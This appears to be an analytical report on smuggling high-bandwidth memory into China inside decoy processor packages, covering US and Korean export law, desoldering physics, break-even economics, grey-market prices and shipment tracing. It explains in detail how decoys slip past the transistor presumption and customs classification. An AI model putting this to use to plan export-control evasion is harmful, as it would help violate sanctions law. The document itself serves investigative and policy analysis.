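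A decoy would easily pass the transistor test. At an assumed 30 million transistors per square millimetre, a 50-square-millimetre die has about 1.5 billion, one-twentieth of the limit, and transistors in the memory dies do not count. A smuggler could also avoid the presumption altogether by having the decoy made with an older manufacturing process. The presumption binds only foundries and packaging houses, so a design firm that takes delivery of the packages and exports them itself does not have to rebut it.

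BIS's earlier warning sign also misses decoys. Since 2023, foundries have had to look more closely at a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. Both measures catch powerful chips that someone has described as weak, but a decoy is as weak as its owner claims.

The paperwork may still help investigators. When a foundry makes chips for a designer that has supplied information but does not yet have BIS's approval, it must send BIS a quarterly report on any chips that fall under paragraph a or that it must presume fall under it. The report lists the designer, products and quantities. BIS, which enforces the rule, would therefore have the company name of a smuggler who used a modern process and relied on this arrangement.

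Parts of 3A090 are loosely drafted. One passage in the note tells foundries to presume that a chip falls under paragraph a if the finished package has *fewer* than 30 billion transistors. The rest of the note implies the opposite, and BIS's explanation describes packages that exceed the limit. BIS reprinted the passage unchanged in February 2025. Read literally, the passage would cover almost every decoy made on a modern process, but it looks like a mistake and would be a poor basis for a prosecution.

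### South Korea's own law

South Korea controls exports mainly through its Foreign Trade Act. The trade ministry publishes a list of strategic goods, and a company needs a permit to export anything on it. The list largely follows international agreements, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states coordinate controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. The United States adopted entry 3A090 alone, outside Wassenaar, so paragraph c does not by itself make an HBM stack a strategic good in South Korea. Unless South Korea has listed HBM separately, a Korean company could break the American rule without breaking the Korean permit requirement.

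The Foreign Trade Act also has a catch-all provision for goods that are not on the list. Exporters need a "situational permit" if they know or have reason to suspect that a buyer will use the goods for weapons. The provision does not obviously cover memory for a commercial data centre, although the US government justified its own control partly by the military uses of AI. A Korean prosecutor would need evidence about the particular buyer.

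Customs law may be easier to apply. South Korea's Customs Act penalises false export declarations. An exporter who declares a package as a low-end processor while hiding the memory inside it could be liable whether or not the memory is a strategic good. But this applies only if the package leaves from South Korea, not from Taiwan or Southeast Asia.

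## Whether the memory can be removed and used again

The decoy route is useful only if the memory still works after a workshop removes it from the processor. The stack must then survive being attached again, to the accelerator the buyer wants to build. It is disputed whether a stack can survive even the removal.

### The dispute over desoldering

The argument began in 2025 over earlier packages that held HBM2E. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reported in the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the Taiwanese chip design company Faraday Technology was shipping such packages to China, where buyers could recover the memory by desoldering it. Faraday denied breaking export rules. According to TechRadar, its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that nobody could recover HBM by desoldering it. In November 2026, however, the people interviewed by The Information described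 workshops in Shenzhen that do exactly this as a business.

Wang had a reason to say so, because if nobody can recover the memory, Faraday's packages cannot have been a disguise for it. The SemiAnalysis analysts introduced their account of how the packages were built with "We think" and did not mention anyone who had taken one apart. The 2026 sources make money from the trade, but they also said that many stacks crack or warp, which a seller trying to promote the product would have left out.

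The two sides may also have had different packages in mind. Patel and colleagues suspected that Faraday's packages were designed to be easy to take apart, and wrote that the memory was packaged only "in the loosest way possible". A follow-up, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), called them "non-functional chips with HBM". Wang's statement is plausible as a warning about ordinary commercial packages, but a single working stack recovered from any package would refute it as a claim about every possible package.

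Darth Sahara claims that brokers also sell stacks from old Nvidia accelerators. If this is true, somebody in China is already removing memory from packages built to last for years, which should be harder than removing it from a decoy. But the claim came with no test results, and the stacks may not work even if brokers are selling them.

### How a stack is attached

In a typical accelerator, tiny solder joints called micro-bumps connect the bottom of the stack to a silicon interposer, and larger solder joints connect the interposer to the package substrate. Micro-bumps also join the dies inside an HBM3E stack. *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages* (Do, Wee and colleagues, 2026), a review from Chung-Ang University in Seoul, puts the spacing of these inner joints at around 40 micrometres or less, about half the width of a human hair. After removal, a stack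 can be reattached only if nearly all of its more than a thousand contacts are clean and undamaged.

Manufacturers usually reinforce the stack's solder joints by filling the gaps around them with underfill, a liquid resin that hardens and locks the parts together. The resin spreads mechanical stress across the whole chip, so the small joints do not have to bear it alone, according to *Underfill*, a review of these materials by Plachý, Pražanová and colleagues (2025). A moulding compound often surrounds the chips as well.

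Underfill is probably the best technical argument for Wang's position. This hardened resin still holds the stack after the solder melts, and pulling on the stack can break the silicon before the resin gives way. Plachý and colleagues note that repairers can usually remove a part only if the manufacturer used an underfill that allows it, and that even then they risk damaging the circuit board. They were describing finished packages on circuit boards, which have larger and more widely spaced joints than an HBM stack.

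### How heat warps and cracks it

Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius of heating, and the organic material of a typical substrate by 14 to 24, according to *Recent Advances in Performance-Driven Multiscale Strategies for Epoxy-Based Underfill Materials* (2026). Over the 11 mm width of a stack, the difference is roughly 1.3 to 2.4 micrometres for every ten degrees. A silicon interposer expands at the same rate as the stack above it but is wider, so its mismatch with the substrate is larger.

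Because the layers are fixed together, they cannot expand freely, so they bend and stress builds up at the corners and edges. *Floorplet* (2023), a study of how to arrange chips in a package, lists cracked chips and substrates among the results of this warping, and identifies the joints at the edge of the interposer as the most likely to deform.

HBM is especially vulnerable because its dies are so thin. A twelve-layer stack fits thirteen dies, counting the base, into 0.72 mm, an average of 55 micrometres for each die and the joint beneath it. *Effect of Wafer Level Underfill on the Microbump Reliability* (2017) examined stacked chips of about this thickness under repeated heating and cooling. A chip 50 micrometres thick bent by up to about a third of a micrometre, most of all near the outermost joints. That is a small movement, but the test represented ordinary wear, which is much gentler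 than removing a stack.

The stack also has weak points inside it. When heated, the copper in the through-silicon vias expands more than the silicon around it and pushes outwards, which can eventually crack the silicon or separate layers. According to Do and colleagues, the stack becomes less stiff where layers separate, so it bends more and pulls further layers apart. The gaps also trap heat when the memory is running. The heat that loosens the joints under a stack also reaches the joints inside it, so a workshop can damage the memory without leaving a mark on the outside.

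The Korean retellings fit this physics. 서 wrote that heating a package too quickly or for too long can warp or crack the memory, and 한 gave nearly the same account. Rapid heating leaves some parts of a package hotter than others, which adds to the stress from unequal expansion. The match makes the story only a little more credible, because anyone who has worked in chip packaging would know that stacks fail this way.

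Some of the damage might not show up for months, because a small crack or a partly separated layer may pass a quick electrical test and then grow as the accelerator heats and cools in use. Do and colleagues conclude that no single measurement is enough to judge the long-term reliability of an HBM package, and recommend combining repeated heating, electrical stress and physical inspection. A Shenzhen workshop that sells loose stacks has little reason to run all these tests.

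### Why a decoy could be easier to take apart

The maker of a commercial accelerator has to attach the memory firmly enough to survive years of use beside a hot processor. Because nobody intends to run the decoy, its designer can use a much less durable attachment that only has to last until the package reaches Shenzhen. The difficulty of removing stacks from Nvidia's products is therefore fairly weak evidence that they are hard to remove from decoys.

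A weaker attachment can leave the memory more vulnerable to shocks, which underfill also protects against. Plachý and colleagues report that small packages mounted on circuit boards without underfill often pass temperature tests but fail drop tests. The decoys travel in luggage and car boots. Stan wrote that many stacks crack or warp "along the way", which could mean on the journey as well as in the workshop.

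An unusually weak attachment would also be hard to explain to a packaging house, because a customer who buys the most expensive memory available normally wants it to stay attached. If investigators found a package built this way, its construction could help show that the memory was always meant to be removed, which bears on the legal question of the package's dominant function.

### Attaching the memory a second time

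A buyer with a working stack still needs it bonded to an accelerator, and each bonding step can fail. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026), a cost model for processors made of several chips, multiplies the success rate for bonding chips to the interposer by the rate for bonding the interposer to the substrate. Losses add up quickly because one bad stack can ruin an accelerator that carries eight.

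Suppose that each recovered stack has a 95 percent chance of surviving the second attachment and working afterwards. The chance that all eight do is 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 66 percent. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), another cost model, has a formula for the value of good chips lost in failed assemblies. In a simplified form that counts only the stacks, it is:

Loss per working accelerator = value of the stacks × (1 / share of assemblies that work − 1)

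Eight stacks at $4,000 each cost $32,000, so a buyer who succeeds with 66 percent of accelerators loses about $16,000 of memory for each one that works. If each individual stack has a 99 percent chance of success, the loss falls to about $2,700. Both percentages are assumptions, and the calculations leave out the processors lost with the memory.

Better testing would reduce these losses. *CATCH* (2025), a third cost model, compared levels of testing for a sixteen-chip graph processor, which handles data about networks of linked items. Tests that caught 95 percent of faults gave the lowest total cost, and tests that caught only half gave the highest, because many good chips ended up in failed assemblies. A buyer of recovered stacks faces a similar problem, but starts with parts of unknown history.

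Joining HBM to accelerators is difficult even for companies with new memory and the best equipment. Patterson (2026), in *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say*, quoted Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint on the "high scrap costs" of this work at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The cost models also assume that a manufacturer throws away the good chips in a failed assembly, which suggests that recovering them is not normally worthwhile, but not that it is impossible. A manufacturer has to guarantee its products and can buy new memory legally, while a Chinese company with no legal supply may accept a part that fails early.

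### How many stacks have to survive

The trade can absorb heavy losses if the price is high enough. Let P be the price of a recovered stack, c the cost of each attempt and s the share of stacks that survive. The average profit per attempt is then:

Profit = s × P − c

The trade breaks even when s = c / P. The cost c covers buying one stack, its share of the decoy and the packaging, transport, and removal, whether or not the stack survives. No published account gives this figure. At the $4,000 price quoted by a Shenzhen broker and an assumed cost of $1,000, the break-even share is 1,000 / 4,000, or 25 percent, so a workshop could ruin three out of four stacks without losing money.

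The table shows the break-even share at other prices and assumed costs.

| Price of a recovered stack | Assumed cost $500 | Assumed cost $1,000 | Assumed cost $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100% | Loss even if all survive | Loss even if all survive |
| $1,000 | 50% | 100% | Loss even if all survive |
| $2,000 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| $3,000 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| $4,000 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

If each attempt cost $1,000, a workshop that saved 40 percent of its stacks would make an average profit of $600 per attempt at today's price and would break even if the price fell to $2,500. The broker said that HBM3E sold for several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the workshop would have lost money even if every stack had survived. The method could therefore have gone from unprofitable in late 2025 to profitable a year later with no improvement in technique.

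TechRadar wrote that failure rates are high but that the margins are large enough for nobody involved to mind. That may be right, but the margins depend on cost as well as price. If the worldwide shortage has also raised what smugglers pay for new stacks, the break-even share may have fallen much less than the price rise suggests. Buyers may also pay less for recovered stacks than for unused ones. A 20 percent discount would reduce the price to $3,200 and raise the break-even share to about 31 percent at the assumed cost of $1,000.

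### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be for a laboratory to try to recover the memory from an intact decoy package. One stack that worked at full speed afterwards would disprove Wang's claim in its absolute form. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the workshops may have more practice than the laboratory. But if people with comparable skill tried twenty stacks and none survived, the true survival rate would very likely be below 14 percent, too low for the trade to be profitable at a price of $4,000 and an assumed cost of $1,000.

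Loose stacks bought in Shenzhen would be easier to get but would be weaker evidence, because some may never have been attached to anything. An examiner would have to look for traces of earlier solder and resin, run the memory long enough to expose hidden damage, and compare it with new stacks. Acoustic microscopy, which uses sound waves to image the inside of a part, can reveal cracks in underfill, according to *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging* (2025). Defects in the solder joints are usually smaller and harder to find.

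Measuring the failure rate would require a workshop's records of every attempt, not only of the stacks it sold. It would also require buyers' records, because the workshop would otherwise count a stack that fails during the second attachment as a success.

A recovered stack inside a finished accelerator would show that the whole process can work. A Samsung or SK hynix mark would not prove that the stack had been recovered, since Chinese companies bought Korean memory before the controls began. A manufacturing date after December 2024 would rule out that stockpile, but the stack could still have entered China unattached to any processor. To link it to a decoy, an examiner would need signs that it had been attached twice, or a serial number that the manufacturer could trace to an order from the smuggler's design firm.

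## What prices and supply figures show about demand in China

A single Shenzhen broker, quoted by The Information, put the price of an HBM3E stack at about $4,000 in November 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The figure can be checked against other evidence, because memory prices also affect what Chinese accelerators cost and what Huawei and CXMT choose to make.

### What a stack is worth to its buyer

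An accelerator has to read the model's weights on every pass, so if it produces one token per pass for one user, its top speed is:

Tokens per second = number of stacks × data rate per stack / data read per token

Suppose a model must read 40 billion weights of one byte each, or 40 GB, to produce each token. Eight HBM3E stacks at 1.2 TB/s each deliver 9.6 TB/s, enough to read 40 GB 240 times a second, so the user gets at most 240 tokens a second. Four stacks give at most 120. A processor with ten times the computing power would not raise either limit.

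Real systems run below this limit because they never sustain the peak data rate and must also read the record of the conversation. Developers can get more than one token from a pass, for example by having a small model guess several tokens that the large model checks together. Even so, an accelerator with twice the data rate still produces tokens about twice as fast.

Memory speed matters less when an accelerator processes a user's prompt. The accelerator can handle many tokens in one pass, reading the weights once for all of them, so the processor's speed usually sets the limit. Huawei has split its Ascend 950 line accordingly. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily, describes two kinds of memory that Huawei announced for the line in September 2025. HiBL 1.0, the cheaper kind, is for processing prompts and for recommendation systems.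 HiZQ 2.0, for training models and generating text, holds 144 GB and transfers 4 TB/s. In the example above, an accelerator with HiZQ 2.0 could write at most 100 tokens a second.

### The broker's price

An accelerator usually carries six to eight stacks, according to 한. At the broker's price, the memory for one accelerator costs $24,000 to $32,000. If "several hundred dollars" meant $500, the same memory cost $3,000 to $4,000 a year earlier.

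The US ban had already been in force for eleven months at that point, so it alone cannot explain a price of $4,000. Memory has since become scarce everywhere. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reported that memory costs had risen five to seven times since early 2025, as makers moved production to memory for AI servers. The broker's figures imply a fivefold rise if the earlier price was $800 and a thirteenfold rise if it was $300, so the worldwide shortage could account for much of the increase. Chinese companies may also have been using up the stockpile they built before the ban, which would have kept the price low at first.

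Memory makers negotiate HBM contracts privately, so grey-market prices can only be compared with legitimate ones indirectly. The best comparison is in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), published on 10 September, whose sources said that grey-market HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If "several" means three to five, a Chinese price of $4,000 implies a legitimate price of roughly $800 to $1,330. This estimate is rough because the sources spoke two months before the broker's figure appeared and did not single out HBM3E.

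A smuggler who pays about $1,000 for a new stack has other costs and loses some stacks during removal, so the high price in Shenzhen does not guarantee a large profit.

Prices outside China also give some reason to doubt the broker's earlier price. If Chinese buyers were already paying at least three times the outside price in late 2025, a stack that sold for $800 in China would have cost less than $270 elsewhere. The premium may have been much smaller then, or the broker may have remembered too low a figure. The roughly tenfold rise is therefore less certain than the current price.

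### What accelerators sell for

Reuters reported that Chinese companies had sharply raised their accelerator prices because HBM had become so expensive. In the table, the earlier prices for the 950DT and the percentage for the 910C are calculated from the other figures.

| Product | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 167,000 to 208,000 yuan in July | above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) | 20 to 50% |
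| Cambricon 690 | unknown | unknown | 20 to 30% in two months |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan in January | above 80,000 yuan | about 30% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan in January | above 110,000 yuan | about 22% |

Two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had made increases similar to Cambricon's.

These prices are useful because Reuters' sources were describing quotes for accelerators, which would not change if the broker had exaggerated his prices for loose memory. But the sources are also anonymous, and the companies did not respond to Reuters. The 950DT and 690 figures were also quotes given before the products went on general sale, so customers may have negotiated lower prices.

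Cambricon told the 21st Century Business Herald that it had not announced a price rise and that investors should not believe market rumours, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. This is a weak denial, because a company can quote customers higher prices without announcing them.

The price of an accelerator limits what a sensible buyer would pay for its memory:

Highest price per stack = (value of the accelerator − cost of everything else) / number of stacks

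The table applies this to an accelerator worth $37,255, the quoted price of the 950DT. The other costs, for the processor, packaging, circuit board and seller's profit, are assumptions.

| Other costs | Four stacks | Six stacks | Eight stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $8,064 | $5,376 | $4,032 |
| $10,000 | $6,814 | $4,543 | $3,407 |
| $15,000 | $5,564 | $3,709 | $2,782 |

The 950DT's 144 GB would take four HBM3E stacks of 36 GB or six of 24 GB. With four or six stacks, a buyer building a comparable accelerator could pay the broker's price of $4,000 a stack in every case except six stacks with other costs of $15,000, where the most it could pay is slightly less. With eight stacks, the buyer could pay $4,000 only if other costs were very low. The broker's price is therefore believable, though the memory would account for much of an accelerator's value.

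Huawei cannot be paying the broker's price of $4,000 a stack for all its memory. At the exchange rate Reuters used, the 950PR sells for about $11,900 and the 910C for about $16,400. Three stacks at $4,000 would cost more than a whole 950PR, and five would cost more than a 910C. The 910C uses an older generation of HBM and the 950PR uses Huawei's cheaper kind, so neither needs the part the broker sells. Multiplying $4,000 by the number of stacks in all Chinese accelerators would greatly overstate the size of the market.

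The speed of the increases is harder to reconcile with the broker's account. The quoted price of a 950DT rose by between roughly $6,200 and $12,400 in two months. If the price of a stack had risen steadily from $500 to $4,000, six stacks would have added only about $3,500 in that time. Memory prices may have jumped over the summer, or Huawei may also have raised its profit.

Reuters reported that Iluvatar CoreX had doubled this year's shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 processors, and had given ByteDance some that Iluvatar had intended to use itself. With customers this short of computing power, accelerator makers could have charged more even if memory had cost the same as before. The accelerator prices therefore support the claim that memory in China is very expensive, but they cannot confirm the $4,000 figure.

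### The shortage outside China

Smugglers compete for memory with the world's largest technology companies. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that SK hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*, an article by 李 (2026) for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The two Korean makers' combined 83 percent is consistent with 한's figure of more than 80 percent.

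More supply will take years to arrive. In June, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that growth depends on new factories, which need buildings, skilled workers and energy, according to 观察者网. Micron expects the memory market to stay tight beyond 2027.

The research firm TrendForce forecasts that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM supply will fall from 55 percent in 2026 to 42 percent in 2027, according to *젠슨 황發 거세지는 中 수출 통제…삼성·SK도 영향권* (장, 2026) in ZDNet Korea. Google and other buyers are taking more, so the drop will leave little spare memory for anyone else. An industry source told 장 in early December that the AI memory market as a whole was still short of supply.

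The shortage makes the smuggler's story harder to believe. When memory is scarce, its makers have good reason to serve large, established customers first. A small design firm whose processors nobody buys would be among the last served, and a large order from it would attract attention. The smuggler could have arranged his orders before supply became so tight. He could also have bought from a distributor or paid above the usual price, but either would raise his costs. If his firm gets only what larger customers leave, the decoy route may carry few stacks, however much buyers in Shenzhen are willing to pay.

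Chinese cloud companies that had obtained Nvidia processors through other countries now face delays to their data centres because of new American pressure on Nvidia, Jang reported. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent recently cut some of their orders for data-centre storage drives from Samsung and SK hynix. The delays could temporarily reduce demand for HBM. But companies that can no longer get Nvidia processors may turn to Huawei's, which would bring more buyers to the Shenzhen memory market.

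### What CXMT can supply

CXMT is the most obvious domestic alternative to smuggled memory. It has made HBM3E on a small scale since August 2026, in what the industry calls risk production, which begins before the manufacturing process has proved reliable. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production. Popa (2026), summarizing a late-October Reuters report in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, wrote that CXMT would start production within two months.

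Most of CXMT's output is still unusable, and most of the losses seem to come from making the silicon. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gave success rates of 30 percent for that stage and 70 percent for the later stacking and packaging. Success rates at successive stages multiply, so the overall rate would be 21 percent, close to the 20 percent given in the same article. The article itself described the second figure as an addition to the first. At 21 percent, CXMT has to make the silicon for nearly five stacks to sell one, while SK hynix, where about 70 percent is usable, needs enough for about one and a half.

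CXMT's usable stacks may also be slower than Korean ones. HardverFokusz.hu wrote that CXMT builds them with eight layers and that they perform more like HBM3. Eight stacks running at HBM3's 819 GB/s each would limit the accelerator in the earlier example to about 164 tokens a second, compared with 240 for HBM3E. Buyers would have reason to pay more for Korean memory even if CXMT could make plenty.

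CXMT decided to start production with most of its output going to waste, which a company would normally hesitate to do. Hess interpreted the decision as a sign of how short of memory China is, and the prices make this plausible. If CXMT could charge $4,000 for a working stack, a 21 percent yield would bring in $840 per stack attempted. In late 2025, it might not have earned that much per stack even if all of them had worked. The decision is therefore some independent evidence that HBM is expensive in China, from a company risking its own money. It isn't conclusive, because CXMT may also want the experience or be responding to the government's wish for domestic AI chips.

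CXMT has profitable uses for its factories besides making HBM. Its share of worldwide DRAM revenue rose from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 percent a year later, according to the Counterpoint figures that 李 reported. Ordinary memory is scarce too, and it is far easier to make. US controls keep CXMT from buying some of the machines for making HBM, so it is also working on custom memory that it would stack in three dimensions with a processor, according to *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026), published by Wccftech in July. It is still uncertain whether these designs can match HBM for running AI models.

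### Huawei's own memory and the Ascend 960DT

Huawei has not explained where or how its HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 memory products are made, according to Reuters. It calls both its own technology, but a company can design a memory product and still buy the DRAM dies from another supplier. The names are therefore poor evidence that Huawei no longer needs foreign memory.

Huawei's research is more advanced than its known production. The programme for an international chip conference in February 2027 includes a Huawei paper on a custom HBM design with 4,096 data connections, four times as many as an HBM3E stack. Huawei has not disclosed the speed of each connection, but at HBM3E's 9.6 Gb/s the total data rate would be about 4.9 TB/s. The design joins five layers by hybrid bonding, which presses copper contacts directly together instead of using solder bumps. This allows many more connections in the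 same space but requires extremely flat surfaces and precise alignment, as 王 explained.

The conference accepts only designs that their makers have built and measured, according to 李, so Huawei must have working silicon. Huawei could still be years from mass-producing the design, and 王 found no confirmed link between the design and the memory planned for the Ascend line.

Sohail (2026), in *Huawei Aims To Reduce The DRAM Supply Shortage*, repeated a claim from an anonymous X account that Huawei, the Chinese government and the memory maker SwaySure are planning a DRAM plant with a capacity of 140,000 wafers a month. Wccftech rated the rumour only 55 percent likely. Even if the rumour is true, the plant would begin with a 28-nanometre process, much coarser than those leading companies use for HBM, so it would do little for Huawei's accelerators at first.

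Huawei's statements to customers suggest that these projects will not meet its needs soon. According to Stan, it told some customers that its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and it asked some to find the memory themselves. Huawei also told customers that the 960DT will perform about twice as well as its existing product, 한 reported. If the comparison is with the 950DT and covers text generation, the new accelerator would need a data rate of about 8 TB/s, which would take seven HBM3E stacks, within the usual range of six to eight.

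The Information reports that Huawei has asked customers to supply memory stacks, which suggests that it cannot buy enough in bulk. If it could, it would probably buy the stacks itself to get a better price and control the quality. Asking customers to supply them also passes on the cost of damaged stacks and some of the legal risk. The practice helps explain how a market in single stacks can exist, since a single stack is useless to a company that buys finished accelerators unless the accelerator maker has agreed to install it.

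This arrangement could raise prices further. Several customers may approach the same brokers, and each broker may ask the same few suppliers, so that a single order looks like several. The broker who quoted $4,000 would see strong demand whether or not orders were being counted more than once. But the account of Huawei's advice comes from The Information's anonymous sources, and Reuters' September report does not mention customers supplying their own memory.

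### Other sources of loose stacks

Decoy packages are only one possible source of the memory on sale in Shenzhen, alongside old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock.

Old accelerators would supply mostly older memory. Nvidia's A100 uses HBM2 or HBM2E and the H100 mainly HBM3, so a dealer who wants HBM3E needs a later product such as the H200. A working H200 is worth keeping whole because people buy loose stacks to build accelerators like it, so dealers are more likely to strip accelerators that have failed. GamersNexus did not report a trade in HBM3E among the repair shops it found. The supply of salvaged HBM3E depends on how many recent accelerators have broken down in China or arrived there as scrap, which is probably a small number compared with the demand for new accelerators.

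Surplus stock could include unused HBM3E in perfect condition. A chip designer has to order memory before it knows how well its product will sell, and if it cancels the product, it may be left with stacks it cannot use. Sending them to China would require a licence, as with any other HBM, but nobody would have to mount them on decoy processors and desolder them later. A Chinese buyer may pay several times as much as a buyer elsewhere, which gives the owner a strong reason to try to sell them there. However, no retelling of the smuggling story names a cancelled project or estimates how much memory has come from one. The shortage also makes it easier to sell a surplus legally.

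HardverFokusz.hu wrote that people take apart Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards to use the processors and memory in AI accelerators. The RTX 5090 has GDDR7, an ordinary kind of graphics memory, so dismantling one adds nothing to the supply of HBM. In a headline, TechRadar put the price of these cards as high as $9,000 but warned that the photographs behind the story might be AI-generated. The trade may show how badly buyers want computing power.

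### Why the price does not reveal the volume

A price of $4,000 a stack in Shenzhen could result from very different amounts of smuggling. Smugglers might bring in a thousand stacks a month, worth $4 million, for a few desperate buyers, or a hundred thousand, worth $400 million, for a much larger group that still cannot get enough. To work out the volume from the price, one would need to know how many stacks Chinese companies would buy at each price and how many they can get elsewhere.

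A programme to build 100,000 accelerators with six memory stacks each needs 600,000 stacks, plus replacements for any that fail. The high price suggests that smugglers and domestic suppliers together have not met demand on this scale, since brokers would otherwise have started to undercut one another.

The price would be more informative if someone recorded it over time. A fall after CXMT increased its output would suggest that buyers accept its memory as a substitute. A jump after police closed a packaging house would mean that the house had probably handled a substantial share of the supply. A difference between the prices of unused and recovered stacks would show how much buyers worry about damage, and might help to show whether a stack was removed from a decoy or arrived loose. The broker gave only two prices, a year apart, without the number of layers, the condition of the stacks or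 the size of the order. Both could be asking prices that few customers paid.

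## What shipment tracing and teardowns found before November 2026

Analysts cannot tell from prices how many stacks crossed the border, so they have tried to trace the goods through company accounts, trade statistics and product teardowns. A year and a half before the November report, they found a very similar route and named companies involved in it.

### CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was shipping HBM2E to the Taiwanese chip design company Faraday Technology. Faraday had the packaging house SPIL package the memory with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, then sent the packages to China, where buyers could desolder the memory. The analysts thought the packages used weak solder with a low melting point to make the memory easy to remove.

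HBM2E is two generations older than the HBM3E now on sale in Shenzhen, but there was still a reason to disguise it because a loose stack needed a US licence. Patel and colleagues called the packaged version "technically allowed" because the processor was slow. They did not discuss whether the package's dominant function was processing, which is the condition for the exclusion.

Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar. Its president also denied that anyone could recover the memory by desoldering. The statement about Huawei does not fully answer the allegation, because Faraday could have sold packages to another firm that passed the memory on. Patel and colleagues described the route in a passage on Huawei's memory supply, but wrote only that "Chinese companies" could recover the stacks. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*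 went further, stating that Huawei was receiving HBM this way, but it supported this by quoting the same SemiAnalysis passage.

### What the company accounts can show

Patel and colleagues pointed to CoAsia's revenue, which they said had "exploded" since the controls came into force. Faraday's revenue jumped at the same time. The table combines figures from Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025), Faraday's results announcement (2025) and a fuller version of it on the industry site Design & Reuse. The approximate figures are calculated from the percentage changes.

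| Quarter | Total revenue (NT$ million) | Revenue from mass production (NT$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | about 2,950 | about 2,180 |
| January to March 2025 | 7,438 | 6,581 |
| April to June 2025 | about 4,490 | about 3,820 |
| July to September 2025 | 3,236 | 2,331 |

Faraday's gross margin fell from 42.8 percent to 20.3 percent in the first quarter of 2025, and only about NT$240 million, or 5 percent, of its roughly NT$4.5 billion in extra revenue became gross profit. A company that buys an expensive component and resells it inside a package at a small markup would have results like these. This fits the SemiAnalysis account, but it also suggests that Faraday was not earning a smuggler's premium. If anyone made a large profit on the memory, it was probably a buyer further along the route.

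Faraday's ordinary packaging business could also have produced the same figures. In October 2024, two months before the HBM ban, Faraday (2024) announced that a packaging platform it had developed with the chip company Kiwimoore had entered mass production. The platform joins chips from several suppliers in one package, so a large customer for it would also have raised Faraday's revenue and lowered its margin. Quartr attributed 78 percent of the first quarter's mass-production revenue to AI and high-performance computing, a category that would include both real accelerators and decoys.

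The accounts are more useful for setting a rough upper limit on the trade. AI Frontiers estimated that 7 million Samsung stacks were worth over $1 billion, or at least $143 each. Faraday's extra revenue in the first quarter was about $137 million at the exchange rate of the time, which would have bought about 960,000 stacks at $143 each if Faraday had spent it all on memory. Unless HBM2E was selling for much less than AI Frontiers assumed, the real number must have been lower, because the money also had to cover the logic dies, the packaging and Faraday's profit.

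### Whether the route closed

On 12 August 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that memory was still reaching China through the three companies. On 8 September, they wrote that they believed the flow had stopped, because revenues had returned to normal. They credited their own work, having raised the matter privately in late January and published it in April.

Faraday's revenue is consistent with this, having fallen by about 40 percent in the second quarter and by another 28 percent in the third. Faraday did not publish its third-quarter results until late October, but companies listed in Taiwan report revenue every month, so the analysts could have seen some of the later decline by then. New monthly figures might explain why they changed their view within four weeks. The August passage also closely resembles the one from April, so they may have reused it without checking whether it was still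 true.

Faraday's revenue would also have fallen if the company had finished one large legitimate order, or if the buyers had moved to a supplier whose accounts nobody was watching. Patel and colleagues allowed for the second possibility, writing that HBM smuggling had not necessarily ended and that "there could be other sources".

### Where the analysts can go wrong

Analysts such as SemiAnalysis combine company accounts with customs statistics and conversations with people in the industry. Customs statistics cover whole countries, so they can reveal a change that no single company has reported, but they seldom show its cause. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) noted a marked rise in "Chinese memory exports routed through Hong Kong", which the firm thought might reflect attempts to get around trade restrictions. Taken literally, the phrase describes memory leaving China, whereas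 the smuggled memory was entering it.

Decoy packages would be especially hard to find in these statistics. Customs services around the world use one code for memory chips and another for processors, including processors combined with memory. A decoy package declared as a processor would therefore be counted as one, and a few thousand would go unnoticed among ordinary shipments. If a commuter then carried the package into the mainland without declaring it, the statistics would not include that part of the journey.

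Industry contacts can fill some of these gaps, but outsiders usually cannot check what they say. According to TrendForce, sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies that ended up with Huawei. SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million. Both could be right, since CSIS gave a minimum, but 2 million dies are enough for 1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use two each, while 2.9 million are enough for 1.45 million.

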